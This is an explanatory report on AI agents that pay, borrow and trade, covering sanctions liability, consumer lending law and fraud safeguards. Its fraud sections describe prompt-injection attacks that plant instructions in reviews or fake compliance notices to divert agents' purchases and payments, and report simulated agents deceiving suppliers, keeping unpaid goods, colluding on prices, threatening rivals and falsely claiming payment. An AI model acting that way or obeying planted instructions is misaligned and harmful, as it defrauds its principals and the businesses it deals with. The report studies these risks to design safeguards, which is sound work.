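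Knowledge still affects the size of the penalty. Under its guidelines, OFAC considers whether managers knew of the conduct, whether they were reckless and what checks they had in place, and it closes many minor cases with a warning or no action. The starting penalty for a non-egregious violation below $1,000 is $1,000, or half the payment's value if the company reports itself. If Larkspur's agent repeated a mistake and made 500 such payments of $40, the starting total would be $500,000, or $10,000 if Larkspur reported them first. Similarly, the GENIUS Act sets penalties for issuers of up to $100,000 a day for material violations of the sanctions programme requirement and up to another $100,000 a day for knowing ones.

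It is less clear whether Larkspur knew about a warning that its agent found but no human read. For example, the agent's log might record that the seller's website gave an address in Tehran. Under its guidelines, OFAC also considers whether a company had "reason to know", given the information readily available to it. A log in Larkspur's own files probably counts as readily available. Larkspur would be in a stronger position if its agent stopped and asked a human whenever it found such a warning.

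Other laws depend more on what humans knew or intended. The main US money-laundering offence requires the accused to know that the money came from some form of crime, and splitting payments counts as structuring only if it is done to avoid the rules. If an agent accepts stolen money or splits a payment and no human knew or intended it, there may be nobody to convict. People who deliberately avoid learning the truth may still be convicted, because courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

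EU sanctions regulations generally excuse a person who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that a payment would break them. A court would have to decide whether Ana should have suspected that an agent looking for the lowest price might find a sanctioned seller. The UK has been closer to the American position since June 2022, when it stopped requiring proof of knowledge or reasonable suspicion for a civil fine.

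Larkspur may not be the only party at risk. An American provider that ran the agent could face a claim that it caused the violation, and so could a foreign customer whose agent sent the payment through a US bank. KPMG advises firms to stop agents from buying in sanctioned or high-risk places by checking the merchant's business category and home country together with internet and shipping addresses. A card network or bank can do much of this checking.

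When an agent pays from a self-custodied wallet, its principal has to do most of the checking. FATF notes that sanctions duties can apply even to individuals who pay each other directly. The agent can compare the seller's address with the crypto addresses on OFAC's list, but a sanctioned seller can create a new address in moments. A small company would do better to limit the agent to sellers whose legal names and countries it has already checked. The agent could then no longer buy from whichever unknown seller is cheapest, which is much of the reason to give it a wallet.

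## Fraud by means of agents and against them

Fraud can involve AI agents in three ways. A criminal can use an agent to cheat a bank or lender, someone can trick another person's agent, or an agent can cheat people without being told to. Statistics on "AI fraud" rarely separate these cases, and most cover humans who use AI as a tool, for example to imitate a voice.

### Criminals who use agents to open accounts and borrow

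A criminal who wants a loan he will not repay needs an identity other than his own. He can steal a real person's details or build a "synthetic identity" from real and invented ones, such as a genuine Social Security number with a false name. The lender normally loses the money. If the identity was stolen, its owner may also have to get the debt removed from her credit record.

Agents make this old fraud cheaper. In an invented example, a successful false application brings in $2,000. A person who spends half an hour on each application, and values that time at $20 an hour, loses money unless at least one in 200 succeeds. If an agent can complete each one for 50 cents, one success in 4,000 is enough to break even. A lender whose checks were good enough to discourage humans may therefore need much better ones.

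The identity checks at account opening should catch these applications. Since each one may look fine by itself, the lender also has to compare them for shared phone numbers, devices or bank accounts. A criminal's agent could apply to dozens of lenders within minutes, before any of the loans appears on a credit record, so lenders would also have to share data quickly. Honest applicants bear some of the cost. Two flatmates who share an address and a laptop, for example, may have to wait for a human to review their applications. (A borrower who repays small loans in order to default on a large one is a different problem, which the section on agents' own records covers.)

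There is little good evidence of how often criminals use agents this way. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, surveyed 1,440 fraud and compliance professionals at financial institutions in 25 countries. According to Fintech News Singapore, 80% of the organisations reported an attack carried out by an AI agent. That figure is hard to trust because software using a customer's phone, internet address and login looks to the bank like the customer, as American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* explains. Interpol warned in March 2026 that criminals were using agents more. There appear to be no public figures on how many false loan applications agents have submitted.

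Fraud by humans with AI tools is better documented. The Philadelphia Fed cites a $35 million theft in which criminals cloned a company director's voice. Visa's Michael Jabbara says that AI has "dramatically lowered the barrier to entry for fraud", because criminals now need less technical skill to attack at scale (American Banker's *Visa sounds the alarm on AI fraud* (2026)). Neither example is evidence of agents committing fraud by themselves. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, but that total covers all internet crime and doesn't show how much of it involved agents.

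### Hidden instructions that make an agent pay

An agent that shops online reads text written by strangers and cannot reliably tell its principal's instructions from ones planted in a web page. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection. A dishonest paper supplier might post a review containing an instruction to buy its brand, and Ana's agent might obey. Ana would be the main victim, but the seller who would otherwise have won the order would lose too.

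Signed mandates offer little protection against this. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a test of Google's payment protocol AP2, found that an attacker can manipulate the agent before anyone signs. The resulting mandate is valid but doesn't reflect what the user wanted.

In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often planted instructions work. They set up a working copy of an online shop and changed only what an ordinary reviewer or seller could, such as reviews, ratings and product details. They tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 1,872 runs with planted instructions, the attacks succeeded 42% to 69% of the time, depending on the agent and model.

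Attacks aimed at the user worked in about half of the runs but disrupted the user's task in fewer than a fifth. The user therefore often received what looked like a properly completed job. In one experiment, the attacks worked best when the attacker wanted something close to what the user had asked for:

| What the planted instruction asked for | Success against BrowserUse | Success against NanoBrowser |
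|---|---|---|
| A product of the kind the user wanted | 71% | 79% |
| A product of a different kind | 31% | 28% |
| Something other than a purchase | 6% | 28% |

Pictures can mislead agents too. In a small test with packs of Diet Pepsi, adding false promotional claims to the image of the least popular pack raised its share of the agent's choices from 10% to 77%. When the shop also showed a low rating for that pack, its share was 23%.

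Both models date from 2025, and Wang and colleagues tested no defences, so these rates may not apply to current agents. More capable agents could be more exposed because they would reach the planted instruction more often. Attacks on BrowserUse succeeded 71% of the time when it started from the shop's home page and 97% when it started at the instruction, apparently because it often failed before reaching the instruction from the home page. But a newer model may be better at ignoring the instruction, which this comparison did not test because only the starting point changed.

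*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results from a market simulated by Microsoft, where AI assistants bought from restaurants and contractors also run by AI. Some of these businesses advertised fake awards, invented reviews, spread scare stories about competitors or planted instructions in their descriptions. Planted instructions often diverted all the payments made by GPT-4o and two small open models, but almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the tricks failed against Gemini 2.5 Flash in this market, yet 54% to 69% of attacks on it succeeded in Wang and colleagues' shop. A bank or shop therefore cannot judge an agent's safety from its model alone.

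In the Microsoft study, every model also accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time. A dishonest seller could exploit this by answering fastest. Developers could probably fix much of the problem by making the agent wait for several offers before it chooses.

Newer results suggest that the best models have become harder to fool. *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (Novak, 2026) reports that in July 2026, scammers in a simulated business could not trick Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 into handing over money. This makes the 2025 results partly out of date, though many people will run their agents on cheaper or older models.

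*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) documents 33 weaknesses on three live platforms. In one attack, a fake compliance notice directs an agent to send its user's payment to the attacker's account. Several widely used commercial models obeyed, but Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, refused, so age and size do not fully predict which models will resist. The diverted payment has valid signatures and a normal-looking record, so the useful check is to compare the receiving account with the one the principal approved.

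Attacks like these have already cost people money. The OECD's entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) reports that Zscaler, a security company, documented two campaigns in which malicious websites caused agents to make payments. The entry's AI-generated summary mentions financial losses but gives no amount.

An attacker may not need to hide anything. Wall Street Journal journalists talked an AI shopkeeper in their newsroom into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). In such a case, the shop's owner bears the loss. A fixed rule against selling below cost would have prevented it, but a check on outgoing payments would not, because the agent gave away goods rather than money.

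### Agents that cheat without being told to

An agent can also harm the people it deals with even when no criminal is involved. The victims are usually suppliers, customers or competitors, though the agent's principal may have to compensate them. Payment checks rarely help, because the deception may be a false promise to pay or a refusal to refund. The other party has to check the agent's statements against its own records.

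Most of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business. In its *Vending-Bench 2* simulation, a model receives $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It buys stock by email from suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Andon Labs tells the model that only its final bank balance counts.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September, reports six runs for each of three newer models. All three deceived suppliers:

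| Model | Average final balance | How it deceived suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments, as a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Made up price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms |

The three models then competed in four more games, and none of them colluded. In a July test of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, by contrast, the models began coordinating prices once they learned they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. The September result on price-fixing is encouraging, but four games are too few to show that the models have stopped colluding, and they are clearly still deceptive.

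Telling a model that only money counts probably encourages this behaviour. An agent that books one hotel room has less reason to lie. But many business owners would give an agent much the same goal as Andon Labs did and not think to add that it should be honest.

The largest count comes from *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026), which examined 2,583 emails between competing agents in 20 simulated years. The agents ran on 13 slightly older models and were told to run a profitable business, with instructions that neither encouraged nor forbade deception. An AI judge, backed by checks against the simulation's records, classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning that they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. AI judges from two other companies gave rates of 11.5% and 10.4%.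 About 65% of the misaligned emails were false factual claims.

The agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked in their bank records. In 73% of these cases, the agent had read those records within the previous simulated day. It is unclear how many of the claims were lies. Using the available summaries of the models' reasoning, Li and colleagues confirmed deliberate intent in 33 of 218 misaligned emails, mostly ones about collusion, and in none of the false factual claims. The summaries leave out much of the reasoning, so some lies may have gone unnoticed. In any case, a supplier should not treat an agent's email saying "we have paid" as evidence of payment.

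Agents were more likely to send a misaligned email if they had recently received one from the same party, with odds 1.65 times as high. Low stock raised the odds by a similar amount, although that link was weaker under the other judges. Models that made more money were neither more nor less likely to mislead, so switching to a more capable model does not solve the problem.

Teaching an agent to resist cheats may also make it better at cheating. Novak reports that Anthropic had dropped training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents by the time it released Claude Opus 4.8, which then did worse than Opus 4.6 at running the vending business. Andon Labs thinks this training had contributed to dishonest dealing. This is one company's interpretation of how a few models behaved, but it is a good reason to test both whether agents cheat and whether they can be cheated.

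#### Trials with real money

Real businesses run by agents have been small, and their main problem has been waste. In April 2026, Andon Labs gave a Gemini-based agent called Mona $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm, with humans making and serving the food. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that within about a month Mona had spent over $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. Some of the spending was on setup, but Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee suggested that Mona forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its working memory.

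Mona had permission to buy supplies, so a check on its authority would have approved every order. A limit for each type of purchase would have caught the glove purchases. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers an earlier trial that was no bigger, with seven real vending machines and a little over $14,000 in total sales. Trials of this size can show how agents fail but not how often they would fail in ordinary use.

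### What payment safeguards achieve and cost

The usual safeguards are spending caps, approval of new payees, delays and separate payment credentials. Only caps have anything close to a measured effect. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, tested fraud-detection software on simulated purchases modelled on real agent payments. They set the software to flag at most 10% of honest shopping sessions, and it flagged 6.5%. It was far better at spotting some problems than others:

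| What happened in the session | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated a payment request that had already gone through | 96% |
| A payment exceeded the agent's limit | 90% |
| The agent split a payment to stay under a limit | 53% |
| Someone swapped the payee | 6% |
| A genuine seller charged 15–70% too much | 3% |
| Nothing was wrong | 6.5% |

The software enforced clear limits well but detected swapped payees no better than chance. It also missed nearly all the overcharging, because prices change in legitimate purchases too. About one legitimate purchase in seven cost over 15% more than the seller had quoted. To catch more of the overcharging, the software would have had to stop about a fifth of legitimate purchases.

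These numbers are rough. Srivastava and Paul work for a company, Gordon AI, and designed both the frauds and the software that looked for them. Each type of fraud had only about 30 test cases, so a result could be off by 19 percentage points either way.

Their data also show why humans cannot check every payment. The median payment was $0.007, and a human review would cost about a dollar, or 143 times as much. For payments this small, it makes more sense to cap an agent's total spending and review it once a week.

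There appear to be no published trials that measure what payee approval, delays or separate credentials do for agent payments. What they should do can still be worked out from the attacks above:

| Safeguard | What it should stop | What gets past it | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Any loss above the cap | Bad purchases below it | Large purchases wait for approval |
| Approval of new payees | Payments diverted to an unknown account | A dishonest seller on an approved marketplace | A question to answer for each new seller |
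| Delay before payment | Fraud that the user notices in time | Fraud that looks like a finished task | Late deliveries and missed offers |
| Separate card, token or sub-account | Access to the user's other money | Misuse of the money set aside | Setting it up and topping it up |

A separate credential with a cap is the best place to start, because it limits losses even when nobody detects the fraud. As with the sub-accounts described earlier, a criminal who takes control of the agent can reach only the money set aside for it. The credential also lets the bank tell the agent's payments from Ana's own.

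Delays are harder to recommend for everyday purchases. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they suspect fraud. That is reasonable for a large transfer to a stranger, but it would not work for an agent that buys data by the second. Delaying only the first payment to a new payee would be a fair compromise.

Payee approval may burden honest users less than it seems to. It limits the agent's choice of sellers, but in the Microsoft study, agents often did worse with more choice. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Those models are now old, and newer ones may handle long lists better. Until someone shows that they do, a short list of approved sellers looks like a precaution with little downside.

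In the attack that worked best in Wang and colleagues' shop, the agent buys a similar product that the attacker prefers. None of the four safeguards would reliably stop this. The price is under the cap, the user has approved the shop, the agent pays with the right card, and if the user checks the order during a delay, she sees roughly what she asked for. She could prevent the attack by naming the exact product, but she would then be doing more of the shopping herself.

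## Borrowing in the name of a person or company

A spending cap limits how much of a principal's money an agent can lose, but an agent that can also borrow may leave the principal owing more than she has. Consumer lending laws are meant to prevent this by giving the lender duties at each stage, from the first quote to the last repayment. Many of these duties are disclosures to the borrower, which work only if a human reads them.

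Suppose Ana needs to fix a leaking roof and tells her agent to find her a three-year personal loan of $10,000. She offers no collateral.

### Comparing lenders and applying

Mills expects AI to automate much of the search for consumer credit by 2030, including quotes, comparisons and paperwork. This should help Ana, since an agent can ask thirty lenders for a price in the time she would need to fill in one form. A lender can usually give a quote after a "soft" search of her credit record, and other lenders can't see that search. They can see a full application, which can also lower her credit score. An agent whose only goal is to get the money may still apply to every lender, whereas a good agent collects quotes and applies once.

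If an American lender refuses Ana credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles her to an adverse-action notice. The lender must normally notify her within 30 days of receiving a complete application and either give its main reasons or tell her how to get them. The reasons must be specific, so "your score was too low" is not enough. These notices help applicants detect discrimination and correct mistakes, and an agent may use them better than Ana would. For example, it could notice that the lender had counted a debt she repaid last year. But if the notice cites low income, an agent that aims only at approval might overstate her income to the next lender.

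The Act's regulations also excuse lenders from sending notices when a third party applied to them for someone who accepted another lender's offer. This exception suits loan brokers, but agents could make it more important, since it could also cover their providers. If Ana's agent applied to 30 lenders and accepted one offer, the other 29 might never explain their decisions, which would make discrimination harder to find.

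### When software reads the disclosure

Before Ana is bound, the Truth in Lending Act requires the lender to tell her what the loan will cost. For a three-year loan at 15% with no fees, the main figures would be:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Amount financed | $10,000 |
| Annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost including most fees | 15% |
| Finance charge, the total cost in dollars | $2,479 |
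| Total of payments | $12,479, or about $347 a month |

The lender must give the borrower these disclosures in a form she can keep, and must make the APR and finance charge stand out. British and EU lenders must give similar information and explain the loan well enough for the borrower to judge whether it suits her.

Disclosure helps borrowers compare loans, which software does better than most people. At the end of a long day, Ana might not notice that a rival loan at 12% would save her $522, but an agent should. Disclosure also makes the person who will owe the money stop and look at the total, partly through bold type. Bold type doesn't have that effect on software, and the benefit disappears if the agent reads the figures and accepts the loan in the same second.

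If the lender sent the disclosure to an electronic address Ana chose, it has probably still complied, whoever opened it. But an older safeguard in the federal E-SIGN Act works poorly when an agent consents for the consumer. Before a lender can replace paper disclosures with electronic ones, the consumer must generally consent in a way that reasonably shows she can open the files, and an agent's click shows only that the agent can open them.

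The European Union's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, allows lenders in its recitals to supply documents in machine-readable form, which would make comparison more reliable. Lenders should send the full file to the agent and send Ana a short summary through a channel the agent does not control.

### Checking that the borrower can repay

A creditworthiness assessment should matter more when an agent applies, because it does not depend on the borrower reading anything. Federal law requires lenders to consider ability to repay for mortgages and credit cards, but no general federal rule requires this for personal loans like Ana's roof loan. Whether a lender assesses her ability to repay depends on state law and the lender's own caution.

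Before a credit card issuer opens an account or raises a limit, the CFPB's *§ 1026.51 Ability to Pay* requires it to consider whether the consumer can make the minimum payments, given her income or assets and her existing debts. Under the regulation's standard method, the issuer assumes that she will use the full new limit from the first day.

An agent could exploit three features of the rule, even by accident. The issuer can rely on the income stated in the application without further inquiry. It has to consider only the facts it knows at the time. It does not have to assume that the applicant will use the full limits on her other cards.

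Suppose Ana earns $4,000 a month and her agent applies for ten cards on one afternoon. Each has a $10,000 limit, charges 24% a year and requires a minimum payment of the month's interest plus 1% of the balance:

| | What each issuer sees | If all ten approve and she uses every limit |
|---|---|---|
| Payments on existing debts | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Minimum payments on new cards | $300 | $3,000 |
| Total | $1,500 | $4,200 |
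| Share of her income | 37.5% | 105% |

All ten issuers could follow the rule and still leave her with payments larger than her income. Spreading the applications over a year would only partly solve this. The tenth issuer would see nine cards on her record but could count no payments for the ones she hadn't used. In practice, many issuers would refuse someone with so many new accounts, though they would do so to protect themselves.

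British rules are stricter. The lender must consider whether the customer can repay from income or savings without borrowing more, missing other payments or seriously harming her finances. It generally should not rely on her own statement of income. Mondaq's *Adoption of a new directive modernising credit for consumers* explains that EU lenders must assess creditworthiness "in the consumer's interest" and verify the information appropriately. Verification protects against an agent that inflates an income or misreads a payslip. But neither system catches ten simultaneous applications, because none of the loans has reached her credit record yet, as with the fraudulent applications described earlier.

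An agent may also tell the lender too much. According to the European Parliament's summary, the Directive limits the assessment to information that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. An agent with access to Ana's files might attach five years of bank statements because the form allows it, and so reveal payments to a clinic.

If an EU lender assesses Ana's creditworthiness incorrectly, it cannot later cancel the loan or worsen its terms for that reason, unless she "knowingly withheld or falsified" information. Suppose her agent invented the income figure and she never saw the form. Read literally, the exception would not apply, because she did not know the figure was false. Lenders will presumably argue that she should answer for what her software wrote. If a court accepted this, a lender could cancel her loan or worsen its terms as if she had lied, even though she had only delegated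 carelessly.

The Directive also gives consumers a right to human intervention when a lender assesses them through automated processing of personal data. They can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and request a review. The Directive therefore guarantees access to a human at the lender, but software may handle everything on the borrower's side.

### Acceptance, withdrawal and repayment

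The rules of attribution described earlier determine whether the agent's acceptance binds Ana. EU consumer law also prohibits a lender from granting credit without the consumer's prior request and explicit agreement, and from inferring her agreement from a pre-ticked box. If she ticks a box to agree, her agreement must be specific and informed.

Courts have not yet decided whether an agent can tick that box for her. A mandate to borrow up to €10,000 for a roof looks like a prior request, but it is less clearly informed agreement to a particular loan whose lender, rate and conditions she has not seen. A cautious EU lender would therefore ask her directly.

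British and EU consumers can generally withdraw from a loan within 14 days without giving a reason. They must return the money within 30 days of withdrawing, with interest for the days they had it. Two weeks' interest on €10,000 at 15% a year would be about €58. Americans have no general right to withdraw from a personal loan, although they have three business days to cancel many loans secured on their homes.

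This right is a good remedy for an agent's mistake if Ana learns of the loan and still has the money. If the agent has already paid a roofer, she has to find €10,000 somewhere else. The Directive helps her learn of the loan. If she receives the disclosure less than a day before she is bound, the lender must send her a reminder of her right to withdraw within a week after the agreement. Agents will usually decide within a day, so these reminders should become routine. A reminder doesn't help her if it goes to an inbox that the agent manages. The agent's mandate could require it to leave borrowed money untouched until she has seen the loan.

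An agent is most clearly useful for repaying loans. It can pay on time, notice cheaper loans and, for British and EU consumers, use their right to repay early. American lenders generally can't make a consumer loan conditional on repayment by recurring electronic transfers, so Ana can keep control of when the money leaves her account. British and EU lenders must show forbearance to borrowers in difficulty, for example by giving them more time. That helps only if somebody tells the lender about the difficulty, and an agent may find it quicker to borrow again than to do so.

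### Debt taken to meet a loose goal

Suppose Ana tells her agent to make sure her rent is never late. In March a client fails to pay her, and she is $1,500 short. Her landlord would charge a $75 late fee. The agent instead borrows $1,500 for a month at a fee of 15%, then repays that loan with a slightly larger one from another lender. If it does this for six months, she owes

$1,500 × 1.15⁶ ≈ $3,470

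and her rent has always been on time. Each lender may also see a borrower who repaid her last loan promptly. The British affordability test is aimed at this situation, since it asks whether the customer can repay without borrowing more. It works only if the lender can tell where the money for the last repayment came from.

The lender never sees the instruction and so cannot fix it, but developers can, by separating permission to spend from permission to borrow and keeping borrowing off unless the principal turns it on. An agent that runs out of money should ask for help. Even an agent with permission to borrow should need further approval before it takes out a new loan to repay an existing debt, unless the new loan is cheaper and no larger than the debt it replaces.

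### Cards and instalment plans

Existing products mostly let agents use credit that a human has already obtained. Robinhood, an American brokerage and finance app, launched a virtual credit card for agents in May 2026. The card is linked to the customer's Robinhood Gold Card but has its own number, which the customer can delete at any time, according to Fortune (2026). Stripe and Ramp, another payment company, also offer virtual cards for agents.

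Robinhood's help page *Agentic Credit Card* describes two settings. The customer can approve each purchase in Robinhood's app, or she can turn approvals off, in which case she must set a monthly limit. The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* reports a third option, which requires approval only for purchases above a chosen amount. The customer must connect the agent herself on a desktop computer. Robinhood states that she is "solely responsible" for what the agent does on her instructions, but this wording cannot remove the statutory limits on liability for stolen cards.

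These controls are sensible, but they limit purchases rather than debt. The issuing bank assesses the customer when she applies for the Gold Card, and the agent's purchases do not trigger a new assessment unless the bank considers raising her limit. Suppose the agent spends its full $500 allowance every month and Ana pays only the interest plus 1% of the balance. After a year she owes about $5,700, although the agent never exceeded its allowance. A cap on the unpaid balance would prevent this.

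The agent can see the history and settings of its own virtual card but nothing else in Ana's Robinhood account. This protects her privacy, but it also prevents the agent from learning from Robinhood whether she is close to her overall limit or carrying a balance at a high rate. Robinhood advertises the card for buying sneakers when the price drops and pays 3% cash back on what the agent buys. At 24% interest, carrying a balance for two months costs Ana more than the cash back she earned on it.

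Instalment credit at checkout, often called "buy now, pay later", creates a new debt with each purchase. Suppose Ana tells her agent to buy a $1,200 laptop but spend no more than $400 this month. An offer of three monthly payments of $400 fits her instructions but leaves her owing $800 after the first payment. She may have wanted the agent to wait for a sale or choose a cheaper laptop. An AP2 mandate that capped the total price at $400 or excluded instalment credit would stop the order.

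The law treats such plans very differently from place to place:

- **United States:** An interest-free plan with no finance charge and no more than four instalments normally falls outside the Truth in Lending rules for instalment loans. In 2024 the CFPB tried to extend some credit card protections to these plans, but it withdrew the measure in 2025.
- **United Kingdom:** Since 15 July 2026, third-party lenders that offer these plans have needed FCA authorisation, and must give customers key information and check that they can afford to repay.
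- **European Union:** The Directive covers most plans from third-party lenders, even when they charge no interest. It exempts some short, free payment deferrals that the shop itself offers.

An agent can accept a dozen small plans in a week, and together they may not be affordable even if each one is. This poses the same problem for the British and EU checks as the ten credit cards, but with smaller sums and more lenders.

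### Agents that lenders pay

An agent's provider may earn a commission from the lender it chooses. If the lender charging 15% pays $300 per customer and the lender charging 12% pays nothing, the provider gains $300 by recommending the worse loan and Ana loses $522. Mills warns that an interface can look neutral when its owner has optimised it for revenue, and that customers who only approve or observe are less likely to notice. An independent agent could instead help customers by comparing the whole market and filtering out manipulative prompts.

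Hidden commissions can be expensive for borrowers, as British car finance shows. In August 2025, the UK Supreme Court ruled on the case of a car buyer whose dealer had arranged his loan. The lender paid the dealer a commission equal to 55% of the loan's total interest and charges, and nobody properly told the buyer. The court found the relationship between lender and borrower unfair. It also held that car dealers did not owe their customers a duty of loyalty when arranging finance, since they were plainly selling cars for their own benefit. A provider that advertises an AI agent as working only for its user would find it harder to argue that it owed the user no such duty.

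British credit brokers must disclose commissions that could affect their recommendations, and EU credit intermediaries must say whether they work with particular lenders or independently. These disclosures don't protect the user if the agent receives them instead, because the conflict of interest is its own provider's. US mortgage rules are a better model because they prohibit paying a loan originator more for steering a borrower into a loan with worse terms. The same ban would suit agents that arrange other consumer loans. Even a flat commission rewards a provider for getting its user to borrow, so a subscription paid by the user is safer.

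### How much less protection businesses get

If Larkspur borrows $30,000 instead of Ana, most of these duties disappear:

| Duty | What a company like Larkspur gets |
|---|---|
| US cost disclosure | No federal right under Truth in Lending; some states, including California and New York, require disclosures for many smaller business loans |
| US reasons for a refusal | Still applies, but a business with annual revenue above $1 million has to ask for the reasons in writing |
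| UK affordability check | None for a loan to a company |
| EU assessment and withdrawal rights | None under the Directive, which covers individuals borrowing outside their trade |

Under British law, a borrower's protection depends partly on legal form. Sole traders and small partnerships get consumer-style protection on business loans of up to £25,000, so the baker who wanted £20,000 for an oven would be covered if she traded in her own name. She would not have this protection if she had formed a company.

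A two-person print shop could rarely afford to have someone read its loan contracts, but an agent may now do it for a few dollars. The agent can convert a fee of "1.3 per dollar advanced" into an annual rate, which federal law does not require the lender to do. Larkspur might therefore gain more than Ana from a careful agent, but it also has more to lose if the agent is careless, because it usually has no right to withdraw.

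In practice, there is often still a check on the agent's borrowing, because lenders to small companies commonly ask an owner for a personal guarantee, a promise to repay if the company doesn't. Authority to borrow for Larkspur does not by itself let an agent pledge Ana's own house and savings, so a prudent lender will want her signature.

### Should a human confirm each new debt?

Lawmakers could require a human to confirm every new debt before it takes effect, or they could let the principal sign a capped mandate in advance and leave the agent to borrow within it. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits, and either approach would set one. There appears to be no published evidence on how borrowers fare under either approach.

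Confirming each loan is much less of a burden than confirming each payment, because an agent may pay for data thousands of times a day, but few households take out more than a handful of loans in a year. Waiting for confirmation also usually costs little. If an agent finds a way to move $5,000 of debt from 24% interest to 12%, each day that Ana takes to answer costs her $1.64. Delay can matter more in an emergency, but someone dealing with a burst pipe at night is probably awake to confirm the loan.

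The main objection is that people approve things without reading them. Mills makes the related point that a financial firm that keeps a person "in the loop" must also be clear about what that person should do and what information they receive. A "confirm" button would add little if the agent wrote the text above it, so the lender or the borrower's bank should write the screen, which should show the monthly payment, the total cost and what the borrower will owe altogether. Confirmation should also require something the agent cannot supply, such as the borrower's fingerprint.

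Supporters of advance mandates can cite credit cards as a precedent. The issuer checks the customer once, against the full limit, and each later purchase adds to her debt without another check. If Ana may borrow $12 for lunch this way, requiring her to confirm a $12 purchase by her agent adds very little protection.

A mandate alone doesn't cap total borrowing when the agent can use several lenders. A card has one issuer that keeps the running total, but an agent could show a $10,000 mandate to ten lenders and borrow $100,000 unless the lenders shared a record of its loans.

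For consumers, the better rule would therefore require a human to confirm each new lender, new instalment provider and increase in a limit. A capped mandate would be enough to draw on an existing credit line, as long as the cap applies to the unpaid balance. Companies need less protection, since boards have long authorised finance staff to borrow up to a set amount. A company's mandate should still state a maximum total debt, a maximum interest rate and an expiry date, and the lender should be able to check how much the agent has already borrowed.

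Lenders may have to build much of this anyway. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers both financial firms and technology providers. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) says that firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) adds that providers whose agents arrange borrowing may need authorisation, which a later section covers. A lender that has to find out what the agent may do could ask the borrower directly and show her the loan at the same time.

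## Loans granted on an agent's own record

When Ana or Larkspur borrows through an agent, the lender assesses Ana or Larkspur. A few crypto services instead check what the agent's wallet contains, whom the agent has paid and whether it repaid earlier loans. They aim to serve agents that run out of money in the middle of profitable work. The safest of these loans hardly depend on the agent's record, and the services that do rely on it appear to have lent very little.

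### A loan against crypto collateral

Aave, a lending pool that runs on smart contracts, lends to any wallet that first deposits tokens worth more than the loan. The contract doesn't check who controls the wallet, so an agent can borrow on the same terms as a human. It tracks the safety of each loan with a number called the health factor:

health factor = collateral × liquidation threshold ÷ debt

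The liquidation threshold is the share of the collateral's value that counts towards the debt, and it varies between tokens. Suppose an agent deposits $1,000 of ether and borrows $600 of stablecoins. At a threshold of 0.8, the health factor is $1,000 × 0.8 ÷ $600, or 1.33. If ether falls by 25%, the collateral is worth $750 and the health factor is exactly 1. If it drops below 1, anyone may repay part of the debt and take collateral worth slightly more. The pool normally recovers its money without anyone having to find the borrower, though a sudden crash can leave it short.

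Chainlink's *Agent Treasury* describes a project in which an agent deposits the stablecoin USDC with Aave, then proposes how much USDC to borrow and whom to pay. The owner approves each plan. The agent must already have more than it borrows, which rules out the agents that most need credit. Because the deposit and the debt are in the same token, a fall in its price poses little risk, but the loan also achieves little. Aave charges borrowers more than it pays depositors. If deposits earn 3% and loans cost 5%, borrowing $600 for a year costs $30, while leaving $600 on deposit earns $18, so the agent would save $12 by spending its own money.

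### A credit line on a human's collateral

Agent Credit removes the need for the agent to own anything. A developer known as aaronjmars launched it on 9 February 2026 as "the first credit line for agents", according to Product Hunt's *Agent Credit* (2026). It uses an Aave feature called credit delegation, and UStack's *agent-credit* describes how it works:

1. A human deposits collateral with Aave from her own wallet.
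2. She approves the agent's wallet to borrow a particular token up to a set amount, such as $500 of USDC.
3. Before each loan, the agent runs a script that checks the amount against a cap per loan and against her approval. The script also checks that the health factor will stay above a minimum, 1.5 by default, and that the agent can pay the transaction fee.
4. The agent signs with its own key and receives the tokens. It never holds the human's key.
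5. The agent repays from what it earns. The human can end its permission by setting the approval to zero.

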